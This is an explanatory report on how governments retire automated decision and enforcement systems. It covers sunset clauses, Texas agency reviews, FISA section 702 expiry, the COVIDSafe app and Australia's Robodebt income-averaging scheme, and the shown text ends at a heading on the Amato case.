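# Sunset reviews and the retirement of automated enforcement systems in government

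## What it means to retire a government decision system

Government agencies use software to decide who qualifies for a benefit, who must pay money back and whom an investigator should visit. An automated decision system is any software, from a fixed arithmetic rule to a trained model, that makes or shapes an official decision about a person. An enforcement system is one that an agency uses to detect, penalise or investigate suspected breaches of rules. Retiring such a system means permanently ending its use in decisions. Switching off the software is usually easier than dealing with its results, which by then appear in letters, debts and case files and have shaped how staff work.

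The definition of a government decision system is deliberately broad. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), which traced 61 paused or cancelled government systems, uses the term for technical systems "designed to help or replace human decision making". Because this includes systems that only help, a system counts even if an officer signs every decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which explains a directive that binds most federal departments, likewise includes software that only gives an officer a score or a summary. The techniques can be old and simple. The directive's list of them, quoted in the Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, begins with rules-based systems and regression, a long-established statistical method.

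A person writes out every step of a fixed rule, whereas a trained model is produced by machine learning. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) sums up machine learning roughly as data-driven prediction: developers supply many past cases, and the software finds which features tend to go with which outcome.

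The Canadian guide excludes software for plain calculations and straightforward legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18. This distinction is hard to apply in enforcement. Subtraction is a plain calculation, but somebody has to choose which two figures to subtract, and a poor choice can produce thousands of wrong debts. The definition should therefore include fixed rules as well as trained models.

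### One claim, from data feed to appeal

Ana, an invented claimant, cleans offices part-time. Her benefit is €600 a month, minus half of anything she earns above €400. The law counts wages in the month she did the work. She earns €500 every month, so her benefit falls by €50 to €550.

In March Ana's employer pays her February wages late, together with her March wages. The tax office records wages by date of payment, so its data feed shows nothing for February and €1,000 for March. Every night the benefit agency copies that feed and runs a fixed rule that recalculates each person's benefit from the tax figure and compares it with what the agency paid. For earnings of €1,000, the rule calculates a benefit of €300. The agency paid Ana €550, so the rule flags an overpayment of €250. The same calculation for February would show that the agency underpaid her by €50, but the programmers wrote the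 rule to check only for money owed to the agency. Ana owes nothing, so this is a wrong flag, or false positive, which means that the system has marked someone who has broken no rule or owes nothing.

The agency cannot investigate every discrepancy, so it bought a model from a vendor, who trained it on several years of closed cases. The model gives each discrepancy a score from 0 to 100, and officers open everything above 70. Ana's scores 82. The officer who opens her case sees the score and the €250, has a few minutes, and approves a notice. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites research finding that people often rubber-stamp what the computer has prepared because they lack the time, context or skills to do otherwise, and that some follow its advice to reduce their own responsibility.

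The agency sends the notice to Ana's old address and gives her 28 days to explain. When she doesn't reply, it records a debt, marks her file for past overpayment and starts withholding €25 a month. She appeals with two payslips after the fourth deduction, by which time the agency has withheld €100.

### What has to end

If the agency switches off the vendor's model in the week her appeal arrives, very little changes. The fixed rule still flags discrepancies every night, and officers work through them in order of date instead of score. For this reason, *Decommission*, a chapter of the Australian Government's technical standard for AI in public agencies, covers the entire production system and treats retiring a single model or dataset as a separate, smaller act.

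Agencies retiring a system can easily overlook a nightly copy of tax data, which another team may have come to rely on, perhaps to check addresses. The Australian Government's *Statement 40* requires agencies to identify which components they will shut down, disable, reuse or repurpose, and to look for dependencies in an impact analysis. Keeping a data link for another purpose may be lawful, but it also makes the retired system easier to restart.

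Retiring a system also means changing staff routines. The office manual tells officers to open cases that score above 70, and managers count debts raised per week. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, calls what remains in an institution after it withdraws a system "debris", and offers a test question for each kind. Two of these questions are whether the workflow still assumes outputs that no longer exist, and whether staff could do the earlier task competently today without the system. The paper is conceptual and measures none of this, but the questions are usable as they stand. The second concerns the fallback process, which is how the work gets done, usually by staff, when the system stops. If the officers who knew how to read a payslip left five years ago, the agency may have a written fallback process, but it has no staff who can carry it out.

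The vendor has a contract and may also hold the scoring logs. If the contract has three years left, the agency will pay for a model it does not use, and somebody will ask why. *The urban right to AI (2026)*, which deals with systems that cities run in public space, recommends that contracts state when the city may pause or roll back a system, and the conditions for decommissioning it and retiring the data. An agency can negotiate those terms far more easily before it signs the contract than after a scandal.

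Someone must also take responsibility for open cases. Some claimants have received a notice and not yet answered, and others are waiting for a hearing. An officer has to look at each file again without the score, and needs evidence to do so. The Australian Government's *Statement 41* requires agencies to keep a system's compliance records even when they wipe its servers. In Ana's case, the stored tax figure and the calculation would let a tribunal see the mistake about dates.

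The last items are the debt and the marker on Ana's file. Frimpong asks whether current records still contain classifications that the withdrawn system produced, and Ana's records do. Next year, a caseworker or a new program will treat the marker as a fact about her. Wind-down means all the steps from the decision to retire a system to its full end, including those for open cases, data, contracts and past decisions.

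### Clauses, conditions and ways of stopping

Seven terms recur in the law and practice of ending such systems, and people use several of them loosely.

| Term | Meaning | What it would look like in Ana's agency |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | A provision that ends a power, body or system on a set date unless someone with authority renews it | The power to match tax data lapses on 30 June unless parliament renews it |
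| Review clause | A duty to examine a system by a set date, with no automatic end if nobody decides anything | The agency must publish a review by 30 June, and matching goes on meanwhile |
| Exit criterion | A measurable condition, fixed in advance, under which a system must stop | Matching stops if more than one in ten sampled flags proves wrong |
| Pause | A temporary halt that leaves the system and its legal basis in place | The agency sends no notices for three months |
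| Repair | A change that lets a system stay in use | Programmers assign wages to the month of work |
| Replacement | Another system takes over the same work | A second vendor's model does the scoring |
| Retirement | The permanent end of a system's use in decisions | Officers check wages against payslips, and the matching does not return |

A regulation with a sunset clause expires if ministers do nothing, whereas one with only a review clause stays in force. Prisk (2011), then a British business minister, set out both in a statement on new regulations. Ministers would have to publish a review within five years, and where a regulation also had a sunset clause, they might need to renew it to keep it in force. British law still relies heavily on review clauses, the weaker form. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC, 2025) describes statutory reviews that officials normally complete within five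 years and then repeat every five years, a cycle that can continue indefinitely.

Even specialists blur the distinction between sunset clauses and review clauses. Zuiderveen Borgesius proposed a "sunset clause" for public-sector AI, under which government would evaluate a system after about three years and then consider abolishing it. Because the system would not end automatically, this is a review clause in the table's terms. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, use the stricter sense of an expiry date that takes effect automatically or depends on a vote of the legislature. They argue that such clauses protect anyone only if they are well drafted and accompanied by a substantive review. Without a review, legislators may renew on trust when the expiry date arrives.

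A legal power and the software that depends on it can end separately. An agency still has the servers after its power to match data lapses, and if it scraps the software but keeps the power, it can buy another system the next year.

An exit criterion triggers retirement when the evidence warrants it, rather than on a set date. NIST's *Manage*, part of the voluntary playbook on AI risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists reasons to deactivate a system, including risks above a tolerance threshold and faults that the organisation lacks the capacity to mitigate. The organisation sets this threshold itself, a weakness because managers under pressure can move it. NIST also treats temporary and permanent removal together, and Redden and colleagues count paused and cancelled systems in one total. But the difference matters greatly to Ana, because after a pause, managers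 can bring the notices back with a single decision.

Repairing a system answers only some objections to it. Correcting the dates removes Ana's flag, but it does nothing for a claimant who objects to the agency reading her tax records at all. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction between repair, which improves a system, and abandonment, which gives up a type of automation altogether. The paper's "abandonment" is broader than retirement because it includes systems that an organisation planned but never built. Replacement falls between repair and abandonment because it removes the old model but keeps the automation.

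Two more terms describe ways a system can stay in use under new rules. A legacy exemption spares systems already in use from a new rule, for a time or until somebody changes the systems. A waiver is an official decision to let a system run without meeting a requirement.

### Two hard cases

In the first case, the agency switches off the rule, the model and the data feed, but goes on collecting old debts. It has retired the system for new claims, but the wind-down is unfinished because every €25 it withholds from Ana still rests on the faulty calculation. The agency can fairly argue that a debt has its own legal standing once the time for appeal has passed, and that many of the old debts are probably correct, so cancelling them all would hand money to people who did owe it. That is a good reason to recheck the debts before cancelling them, but not to keep collecting them unexamined. Most organisations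 in the cases that Johnson and colleagues studied left past decisions alone. Employers did not re-screen rejected résumés, for example, and officials did not reopen closed child-welfare investigations. The exceptions show that mass correction is possible. In one, British exam boards withdrew all the school-leaving grades that an algorithm had assigned and reissued them from teachers' assessments.

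In the second case, the agency announces the end of its system and six months later launches one with a new name and the same data. Johnson and colleagues describe a vendor of crime-forecasting software that renamed itself a month after a large police department stopped using its product. A new name doesn't show that the old system has been retired. The Canadian guide contains a better test, although it was written to decide when a system from before April 2020 loses its legacy exemption. An old system counts as new if it gains better analytical functions, serves a different group of clients or provides a different service, but not if it only receives security patches, a change of hosting or minor retraining. By that standard, an agency that relaunches its system under another name is still running the old one.

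A more direct check is to run Ana's March record through the relaunched software. If it reports €250 again, the agency has not retired the old system. A harder case is a new model that uses the correct dates but was trained on the agency's closed cases, which list Ana's debt as confirmed. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes how a British medical school in the 1980s used its earlier admission files to build a program for sorting applicants. The program reproduced the staff's bias against women and people with an immigrant background. A model trained on old flags can likewise repeat their errors, even if none of the old code remains. The agency has replaced the software in this case, but the old system still affects decisions through its records until the agency corrects them.

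### Stopping too late and stopping too early

Every year that a bad system stays in use, it produces more cases like Ana's. The losses often fall on people with little money to spare. Many of them never appeal, so the agency may see only that it has recovered a lot of debt.

Ending a useful system early also does harm. Some of the people it flags do owe money, and a few have committed fraud. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) says such tools, used appropriately, have real potential to make enforcement more efficient, accurate and consistent, especially in work such as reading voluminous records. It also warns of hidden bias, weak oversight and staff who cede too much authority to the software, and considers these risks greater where people's rights or access to benefits are at stake. Without the software, officers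 may need weeks to do what it did overnight, and two officers may read the same payslips differently. People can also be biased, as the admissions staff were at the medical school whose program learned its bias from them.

The central question is how an agency can decide in advance when and by what test to retire a system, so that it stops a bad one soon enough without discarding a useful one. Besides the system's error rate, the agency needs to know how many wrong debts, missed overpayments and months of delay there would be if staff handled the same caseload. It can find that out only while it still has staff who do the work. Some US officials discovered that they lacked such staff when judges ruled against algorithms that allocated care to people with disabilities. Johnson and colleagues report that the officials scrambled to devise a new process and train human assessors.

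## What older sunset laws achieved for agencies and surveillance powers

Governments set expiry dates for agencies long before anyone proposed them for software. Colorado passed the first general US sunset law in 1976. Until then, a licensing board continued unless a majority of legislators voted to end it, and few legislators had any reason to raise the matter. The Colorado law reversed the default by requiring a majority vote to keep a board. Texas adopted its own sunset law in 1977, after scandals in state and federal government. The Sunset Advisory Commission, which runs the Texas process, found in an early report that more than half the states had passed such laws since 1976.

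Supporters of these laws claim that a deadline makes legislators examine what they would otherwise ignore. Sceptics reply that legislators renew almost everything, or use the deadline to bargain over something else. Half a century of practice has produced evidence for both views.

### How Texas reviews an agency

Each Texas agency covered by the *Texas Sunset Act* has an expiry date in statute. The Sunset Advisory Commission explains that an agency ceases to exist on that date unless legislators vote to keep it, usually for 12 more years. The act gives the review to a commission of ten legislators and two members of the public. People cannot hold the public seats if an agency under review regulates them, if they help run or own more than a tenth of a business that such an agency regulates, or if they are paid to lobby for a related profession or organisation.

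For an agency due to expire on 1 September 2027, the steps run as follows.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Before 1 September 2025 | The agency assesses itself against the statutory criteria, and lists every report the law makes it write, with a view on whether anyone still needs it |
| Before 1 January 2027 | The commission checks the agency's account, consults the state auditor and budget officials, and completes a public report |
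| Before 1 February 2027 | The commission holds public hearings |
| Spring 2027 | The commission sends the legislature its recommendations, an estimate of their cost and a draft bill, and legislators vote |
| 1 September 2027 | If no bill has passed, abolition takes effect |
| 1 September 2028 | The year for winding down ends |

The Sunset Advisory Commission says its staff spend three to eight months reviewing an agency. According to the commission's 2008 guide, an agency is abolished if the bill to continue it fails or if there is no such bill. The agency then keeps its powers for a year so that it can finish its business and wind down.

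The act lists 14 criteria. Several cover what problem the agency was meant to address, how far it has addressed it, and how efficiently. Others cover overlap with other agencies, the handling of complaints, public participation in rule-making, conflicts of interest, and compliance with laws on equal opportunity and privacy. The commission must also consider what federal money the state would lose by abolishing the agency. It assesses cybersecurity too, but may not discuss it in a public hearing.

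The criterion most relevant to enforcement is whether "less restrictive or alternative methods" could adequately protect the public. For agencies that license occupations, the act adds a test of whether the licence guards against a present and recognisable harm, not a speculative one. None of the criteria sets a numerical threshold. The commission can find an agency slow, duplicative and poor at answering complaints and still recommend keeping it, so the criteria guide a review but do not specify when an agency must close.

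### What the reviews produced

According to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, the state has completed 603 reviews since 1977. It abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, about 7 per cent of the reviews, and abolished another 54, or 9 per cent, while moving their work elsewhere or merging them. In the other 84 per cent of reviews, the body continued, often with new instructions.

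These percentages count reviews, and many agencies have been reviewed several times. They also include bodies that the law never threatened with abolition, such as nine of the 12 entities that the Sunset Advisory Commission reviewed in the 2024–25 cycle. An agency that faces an expiry date is therefore somewhat less likely to survive than the totals suggest, though not dramatically so. The Commission's *Summary of Sunset Legislation 80th Legislature* (2007) records that legislators that year continued 14 agencies, abolished one, abolished another but transferred its functions, and gave one a two-year extension for further study.

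Outright abolition has also become rarer, presumably because legislators started with the agencies that were easiest to abolish. An older fact sheet from the Sunset Advisory Commission, with financial estimates running to 2013, already reported 37 of the 42 abolitions.

Abolishing an agency can leave most of its functions in place. In 2025 the Texas legislature ended the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to pass its sunset bill. A separate act moved the lottery and charitable bingo to the state's licensing department, adopted many of the reviewers' recommendations and scheduled a narrower review of the lottery for 2028–29. The transfer was a sensible response to the reviewers' complaint that the commission had been passive in critical functions, but the commission's expiry did nothing for people who objected to state gambling itself, because Texans can still buy lottery tickets.

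The financial case for the process rests on estimates that nobody appears to have checked against later spending. Budget officials made them when the bills were before the legislature. The commission credits the process with $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue, and a return of $17 for every dollar it has received since 1985. Its older fact sheet put the cost of the commission at $37.2 million from 1982 to 2013, against gains of $945.6 million, or about $25 per dollar. The estimated gains can also depend on one item. For the 2025 session the commission expects net savings of about $135 million over five years, but its staff attribute more than $147 million to shorter placement times in a prison rehabilitation programme, so the rest of the package would cost the state money.

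The better evidence for the Texas process is what it changed at agencies that survived. A review of alcohol regulation found laws largely unaltered since 1935, and the resulting bill cut the number of licences and permits from 75 to 36. Over two recent sessions, the process removed 68 types of licence, registration and permit held by more than 100,000 businesses and people, including licences for guard-dog trainers. These were small powers over people's livelihoods, the kind that survive because nobody important has a reason to look at them. Since 2001, 80 per cent of the commission's recommendations to the legislature have become law. That figure slightly overstates the commission's influence, because ten of its 12 members are legislators and can judge in advance what their colleagues will accept. It also doesn't show how many of the changes would have happened anyway.

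### Why some states gave up, and what the deadline buys

Many states that copied Colorado later lost interest. North Carolina repealed its law in 1981. In a 1990 survey in *Public Administration Review*, Richard Kearney found that 36 states had adopted sunset laws and around a dozen had since repealed or suspended them. Brian Baugus and Feler Bose describe the same decline in a 2015 study for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. The reasons were mostly practical. Reviews took a lot of legislators' and staff time, cost money, ended few agencies, and drew heavy lobbying from the groups concerned.

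Sunset reviews can be a heavy expense for small states. Texas spent about $1.2 million a year on its commission in the years to 2013, which is little for a state of that size. A small state with a part-time legislature has to do much the same work to review a board of barbers, even though the board may cost almost nothing to run. Lobbying is a less obvious problem. Licence holders often want their licensing board to survive because it keeps competitors out, so the board's defenders tend to dominate the hearings.

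Texas kept its sunset law, but legislators must pass a sunset bill to keep any agency they consider indispensable, which makes the bill a good place to add other provisions. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that special interests have used the process to make government larger, and it wants to remove what it calls the "must pass" provision.

Legislators can also use a sunset deadline as leverage in a dispute unrelated to the agency. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without passing a bill to continue several agencies, including the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors. The lieutenant governor, who presides over the Senate, had used the missing bill to press the House on property taxes and on a measure about which public toilets transgender people could use. Mulverhill (2017), in *The Texas Sunset Review Process*, reported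 that sunset was a leading concern for lawmakers that summer. The governor called a special session, in which legislators continued the medical board but the toilet bill failed.

Legislators can also quietly avoid a sunset deadline by postponing it or by exempting an agency from abolition. A 2023 bill in the Texas Legislature moved the expiry date of the state's higher-education board from 2025 to 2029. Texas's *S.B. No. 619*, a 2019 act, makes the board of the teachers' pension system subject to review every 12 years but not to abolition. This is reasonable for a pension fund, since nobody would believe a threat to abolish it.

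### Expiry dates on surveillance powers

Congress has used expiry dates on surveillance for a different purpose, to make itself review sweeping powers it had granted in a hurry. The USA PATRIOT Act became law in October 2001, six weeks after the attacks of 11 September, and 16 of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006 and set new expiry dates for the other two, which covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone (section 206) and court orders for business records (section 215).

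From 2006 the National Security Agency (NSA) used section 215, with the approval of a secret court, to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress extended the section in 2010 and again in 2011, while the public and many legislators knew nothing of this use. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed it in 2013. Congress let the provisions expire on 1 June 2015 and a day later passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restored them but ended the bulk collection after six months. They expired again in March 2020 and Congress did not renew them, although agencies could still use them in investigations already under way.

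The clause worked in much the same way each time, but legislators routinely renewed the powers in 2011 and placed a real restriction on them in 2015. By 2015 they knew what the agency was doing, and a federal appeals court had just ruled the bulk collection unlawful. The expiry date gave them an occasion to act on that knowledge, but it had not helped them get it four years earlier. This supports the warning by Molloy and colleagues that legislators without a proper review will renew on trust.

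Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad through US communications companies, without a separate court order for each target. This collection includes messages Americans send to those foreigners. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), Congress enacted the section in 2008 with an automatic repeal date, set a new date at every renewal, and has generally amended the section through those renewals.

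The 2024 renewal is the best case for the view that deadlines produce scrutiny. According to CyberScoop, its backers point to 56 changes that followed the discovery of hundreds of thousands of improper searches. The act banned outright the collection of messages that merely mention a target, and required yearly training for Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) staff who search the data. But a must-pass bill can also carry amendments that expand a power, and this one added information on drug trafficking to the power's purposes and widened the range of companies that must help.

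The effect of the restraints is hard to establish. FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community. But the 2024 act partly wrote the bureau's existing approval procedures into law, and those procedures would probably have caused some of the fall without the act. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for tighter limits, told CyberScoop "I don't think we know" what good the act has done.

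### What happened to section 702 in 2026

The 2024 act set the next expiry for 20 April 2026. Before then, House leaders tried to pass a five-year renewal with revisions, and then the 18-month renewal that President Trump had demanded. About 20 Republicans joined most Democrats to block it. Shortly after two in the morning, the House settled for a ten-day extension by voice vote (PBS, *Senate extends controversial surveillance program used by U.S. spy agencies*, 2026). The president signed it on 18 April (Kim, *Trump Signs FISA Extension Bill Into Law, White House Says*, 2026). On 30 April, the day it ran out, Congress approved another six-week extension, to 12 June, with a House vote of 261 to 111 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026).

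The power outlasted its April expiry date by only 53 days. The House passed a three-year renewal in late April, but it stalled in the Senate in early June. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension, and the next day the section lapsed for the first time since 2008. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) describes the dispute. One group of Republicans wanted the agencies to obtain a warrant before searching for Americans' messages, a question central to how the power works. Democrats had withdrawn their support over the president's choice of a temporary head for the intelligence agencies. A few days after the lapse, the president announced that he would sign a renewal only together with an unrelated elections bill. Legislators did scrutinise the power, but at several points political bargaining decided the outcome.

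Collection then continued as before. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains why. Under the 2008 law, any court order in force when the section ends "shall continue in effect" until the order expires. The surveillance court approves the programme for up to a year at a time, and reportedly did so in March 2026, a month before the original deadline. Companies that received directives under that approval must still obey them or face contempt proceedings, and are still protected from lawsuits when they comply. No court has yet ruled on the present arrangement, but in 2008 the surveillance court upheld directives that had remained in force after an earlier law with similar wording expired.

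According to the Brennan Center, collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, without a new law, the government would generally need an order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The programme had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, so most of it would have to stop.

In mid-July, a month after the lapse, Roll Call found that legislators were in no hurry to renew the section, although some had earlier called renewal a make-or-break task. In November, Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing for renewal before newly elected members arrived. Opponents still wanted a warrant requirement. In early December the section was still lapsed, and Congress had not settled whether to attach a renewal to the annual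 defence bill.

There is a reasonable case for the extra year, since the government credits section 702 with more than 60 per cent of the material in the president's daily intelligence briefing, and an overnight stop could do serious harm. Texas gives its agencies a year to wind down for a similar reason. But a Texas agency cannot extend that year, whereas the executive can get almost a year of surveillance beyond the statute's end date by asking the court for a new approval shortly before it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected to this in 2024, arguing that surveillance could continue even if Congress declined to renew the law. Anyone drafting a sunset clause for software has to decide which approvals, contracts and open cases may continue after the sunset date, and for how long.

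### COVIDSafe, an app with its ending written into law

The Australian government released COVIDSafe in April 2020. The app used Bluetooth to record which users had been near each other, so that health officials could trace an infected person's contacts. In May, Parliament passed a privacy law for the app, the Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020, which set out how the system would end.

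That law left the end date to the health minister, who had to set one once satisfied that the app was no longer needed to prevent or control the spread of the virus in Australia, or was no longer likely to be effective. The minister first had to consult the government's chief medical officer or the national committee of senior health officials, or consider a recommendation from either. Once the date arrived, the agency running the system had to stop collecting data, withdraw the app from download and delete everything in the national data store as soon as it reasonably could. It also had to tell users about the deletion and ask them to remove the app from their phones.

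In August 2022 Mark Butler, who had become health minister after a change of government that May, shut the system down, effective 16 August. He said it had cost more than A$21 million and had found only two infected people whom human contact tracers had missed.

The wind-down was orderly because parliament had settled the hard questions at the start, before anyone had an interest in keeping the data. It was also an easy case because the law barred police from using the records, no debts or penalties were based on them, and contact tracers had kept doing the work by hand. An agency that depends on its software for revenue would give up its data far less readily.

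The test for ending the app worked much less well. The minister could have ended it long before August 2022 under the second part of the test, which was whether the app was likely to be effective. But the law let ministers decide when the test was met, and the government that had launched and promoted the app had little reason to announce that it was useless. An expiry date in April 2021 would have forced that government either to defend the app's results in parliament or to let it lapse.

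## Robodebt in Australia: a debt system that outlasted the warnings

Robodebt is the popular name for an enforcement system that the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to claim back welfare payments. Software compared the earnings people had declared to the welfare agency with the income their employers had reported to the tax office, and raised debts based on the difference, usually without an official checking the file. Unlike COVIDSafe, Robodebt had no law setting out how it would end, and it ended five years after government lawyers first questioned its method.

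The Department of Human Services, later renamed Services Australia, ran Robodebt through its payments service, Centrelink, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the benefits law. In 2022 a new government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, under the former judge Catherine Holmes. She heard 115 witnesses. In her overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal".

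### How averaging created debts

Australian law sets a person's benefit each fortnight by what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office holds only a total for the year or for the period of employment the employer has stated. Human Services had compared tax office records with its own since 2004 and found about 300,000 discrepancies a year. According to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), staff investigated the riskiest 20,000 or so. An officer would read the file, contact the person and, if necessary, require the employer to supply pay details.

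Under Robodebt, the department sent a letter telling the person to go online and explain the discrepancy. If the person did not reply, left gaps or confirmed only the annual total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights of the employment period, a method called income averaging. In any fortnight when the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid, the software raised a debt and could add a 10 per cent penalty. The department then deducted repayments from current benefits and sent debt collectors after former claimants who did not respond.

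Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other 13. The employer reports A$26,000 for the whole financial year. Assume that a claimant can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that.

| Period | Actual income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight | Correct cut in benefit | Cut under averaging |
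|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None, as no benefit is paid | None |
| 13 fortnights on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$450 |

The cut is half of A$900, or A$450 a fortnight, which adds up to a false debt of A$5,850 over 13 fortnights. The penalty would add A$585. If the employer had reported that the job lasted only half the year, the software would have spread the money over the 13 working fortnights and found no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year.

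Glenn, then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, described a very similar real case. Ms H left a job in November 2010, moved house and claimed benefits. Tax records showed her as employed there all year, and the software produced a debt of A$5,874.53. She could not get payslips because the business had changed hands several times. The department eventually reduced the debt to zero.

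Ms H's difficulty with payslips was common. Debts went back five years or more, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Human Services could still legally demand records from employers, but the new process left that work to the claimant. Officials also left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so officials could have expected averaging to decide most cases. By 27 January 2017, 76 per cent of the people put through the online system had debts based on averaging, a total of 99,404.

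### The legal advice that cabinet did not see

In June 2014, Human Services officials outlined the scheme's main features in a minute that identified no legal barrier. Social Services then consulted its own lawyers, who advised late that year that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Separate policy advice warned that the resulting debts could be wrong. The Law Society Journal reports that the Royal Commission found no evidence that Social Services passed this advice to Human Services at the time.

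A version of the objection reached ministers. On 12 February 2015 Human Services sent them a brief noting that, according to Social Services, the proposal would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes. By 3 March officials had drafted a cabinet proposal that said no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the departments would assess income as before. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

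The Royal Commission did not accept that officials had changed the scheme in those weeks. The number of planned reviews was still 866,857, and the estimated gross savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. It concluded that nobody closely involved could have believed averaging had been dropped. A bill to authorise averaging would have had to change retrospectively the rules under which people had received their benefits, and would certainly have met opposition. Avoiding a bill also meant that parliament never debated averaging and had no occasion to attach a sunset clause.

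The May 2015 budget included A$1.7 billion in expected savings over five years from the whole package, most of it from Robodebt. Once a government has booked such savings, stopping the system leaves a gap in the budget, which makes these systems harder to stop in other countries too. The forecast depended on the assumption that hundreds of thousands of unexamined discrepancies must contain hundreds of thousands of debts. This assumption was weak because a discrepancy does not prove an overpayment, and staff had already examined the most promising 20,000 files for each year.

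The original measure would have ended after three financial years, but the government added two more in its 2015 mid-year budget update and another three in the next update. Meanwhile, staff applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. In September 2016 Human Services launched the full online system, sending 20,000 letters a week, although it had not properly evaluated either the pilots or the manual version.

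### How the 2017 investigation helped Robodebt continue

By December 2016 the press was reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of them from a debt collector. There were also reports of a young man's suicide. That month the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the minister that averaging was inaccurate and that old pay records were difficult to find.

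Human Services paused the online system in January 2017, according to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on six people involved in the scheme. The department used the pause to improve how the system treated claimants, but kept averaging their income. The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned Robodebt or drastically revised it at this point. Ministers instead attacked the scheme's critics in the media and insisted that nothing about the method had changed.

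The Ombudsman's office had begun an investigation that covered the scheme's legality. Social Services obtained new advice from one of its in-house lawyers, who wrote that the department could use averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or court decision to support this. Officials gave the Ombudsman that advice and at first withheld the 2014 advice. When his office pressed for earlier advice, they handed it over and said Human Services had since changed the scheme to let people correct the tax data. But the proposal had included that opportunity from the start.

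In his April 2017 report, Glenn wrote that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS", the Department of Human Services. By that standard, the A$5,850 debt in the example counts as accurate until the claimant provides payslips. Glenn also defended the system against the claim that it had a 20 per cent error rate. He said that about 20 per cent of people contacted turned out to owe nothing once they had explained, that the manual process had produced a similar rate, and that it was reasonable to ask people about discrepancies. His point is fair, but the figure excludes wrong debts among people who never managed to explain.

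The report also showed how large the errors could be. In five of its case studies, the department's recalculations cut the combined debt from about A$16,200 to about A$1,200. All five people had complained, so their cases do not give an error rate for the whole scheme. Human Services could not supply one either, because it had never modelled how many debts were too high or too low. Glenn suggested that it test a sizeable sample, including people who had not replied. An exit criterion tied to that sample could have ended Robodebt in 2017. Without one, even a very high error rate would have left the decision about ending the scheme with the managers who were counting on the savings.

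Ministers and officials later cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that Robodebt was lawful, including in response to a critical Senate inquiry. Human Services had hired the consultancy PwC to help repair the system. PwC prepared a critical report, but the department never took delivery of it.

### Tribunal rulings and a draft left unfinished

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Several members at its first level set debts aside because averaging, on its own, could not show what a person had earned in a given fortnight. The law required the head of Social Services to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. If the departments thought the rulings were wrong, they could appeal to the tribunal's second level to settle the point.

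Human Services neither appealed nor changed its practice. It did what the tribunal ordered in each case, usually by finding other evidence, and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore. If the department had appealed and lost, the ruling would have called all the other debts into question, not just the one in dispute.

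Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled against the government on Robodebt five times. The New Daily (2024) reported that he told the Royal Commission he lost his post afterwards. An article he wrote later had more effect than his rulings. In mid-2018 another tribunal member relied on it in finding that averaging was unlawful. Human Services referred that decision to Social Services, which asked the law firm Clayton Utz for an opinion.

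In a draft dated August 2018, the firm advised that the departments could not lawfully determine a person's entitlement by averaging. Social Services never had the draft finalised and did not act on it. The Royal Commission thought officials should at least have gone straight from the draft to the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers. He gave his advice 13 months after the draft arrived.

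The Ombudsman's office raised the legal question again in 2018, and Human Services persuaded it to leave the issue out of its next report. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) said that the departments had made "significant progress" on the 2017 recommendations. Those recommendations dealt with letters, staff training and help for vulnerable people, so the department could make progress on all of them and still raise unlawful debts.

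### The Amato case and the halt

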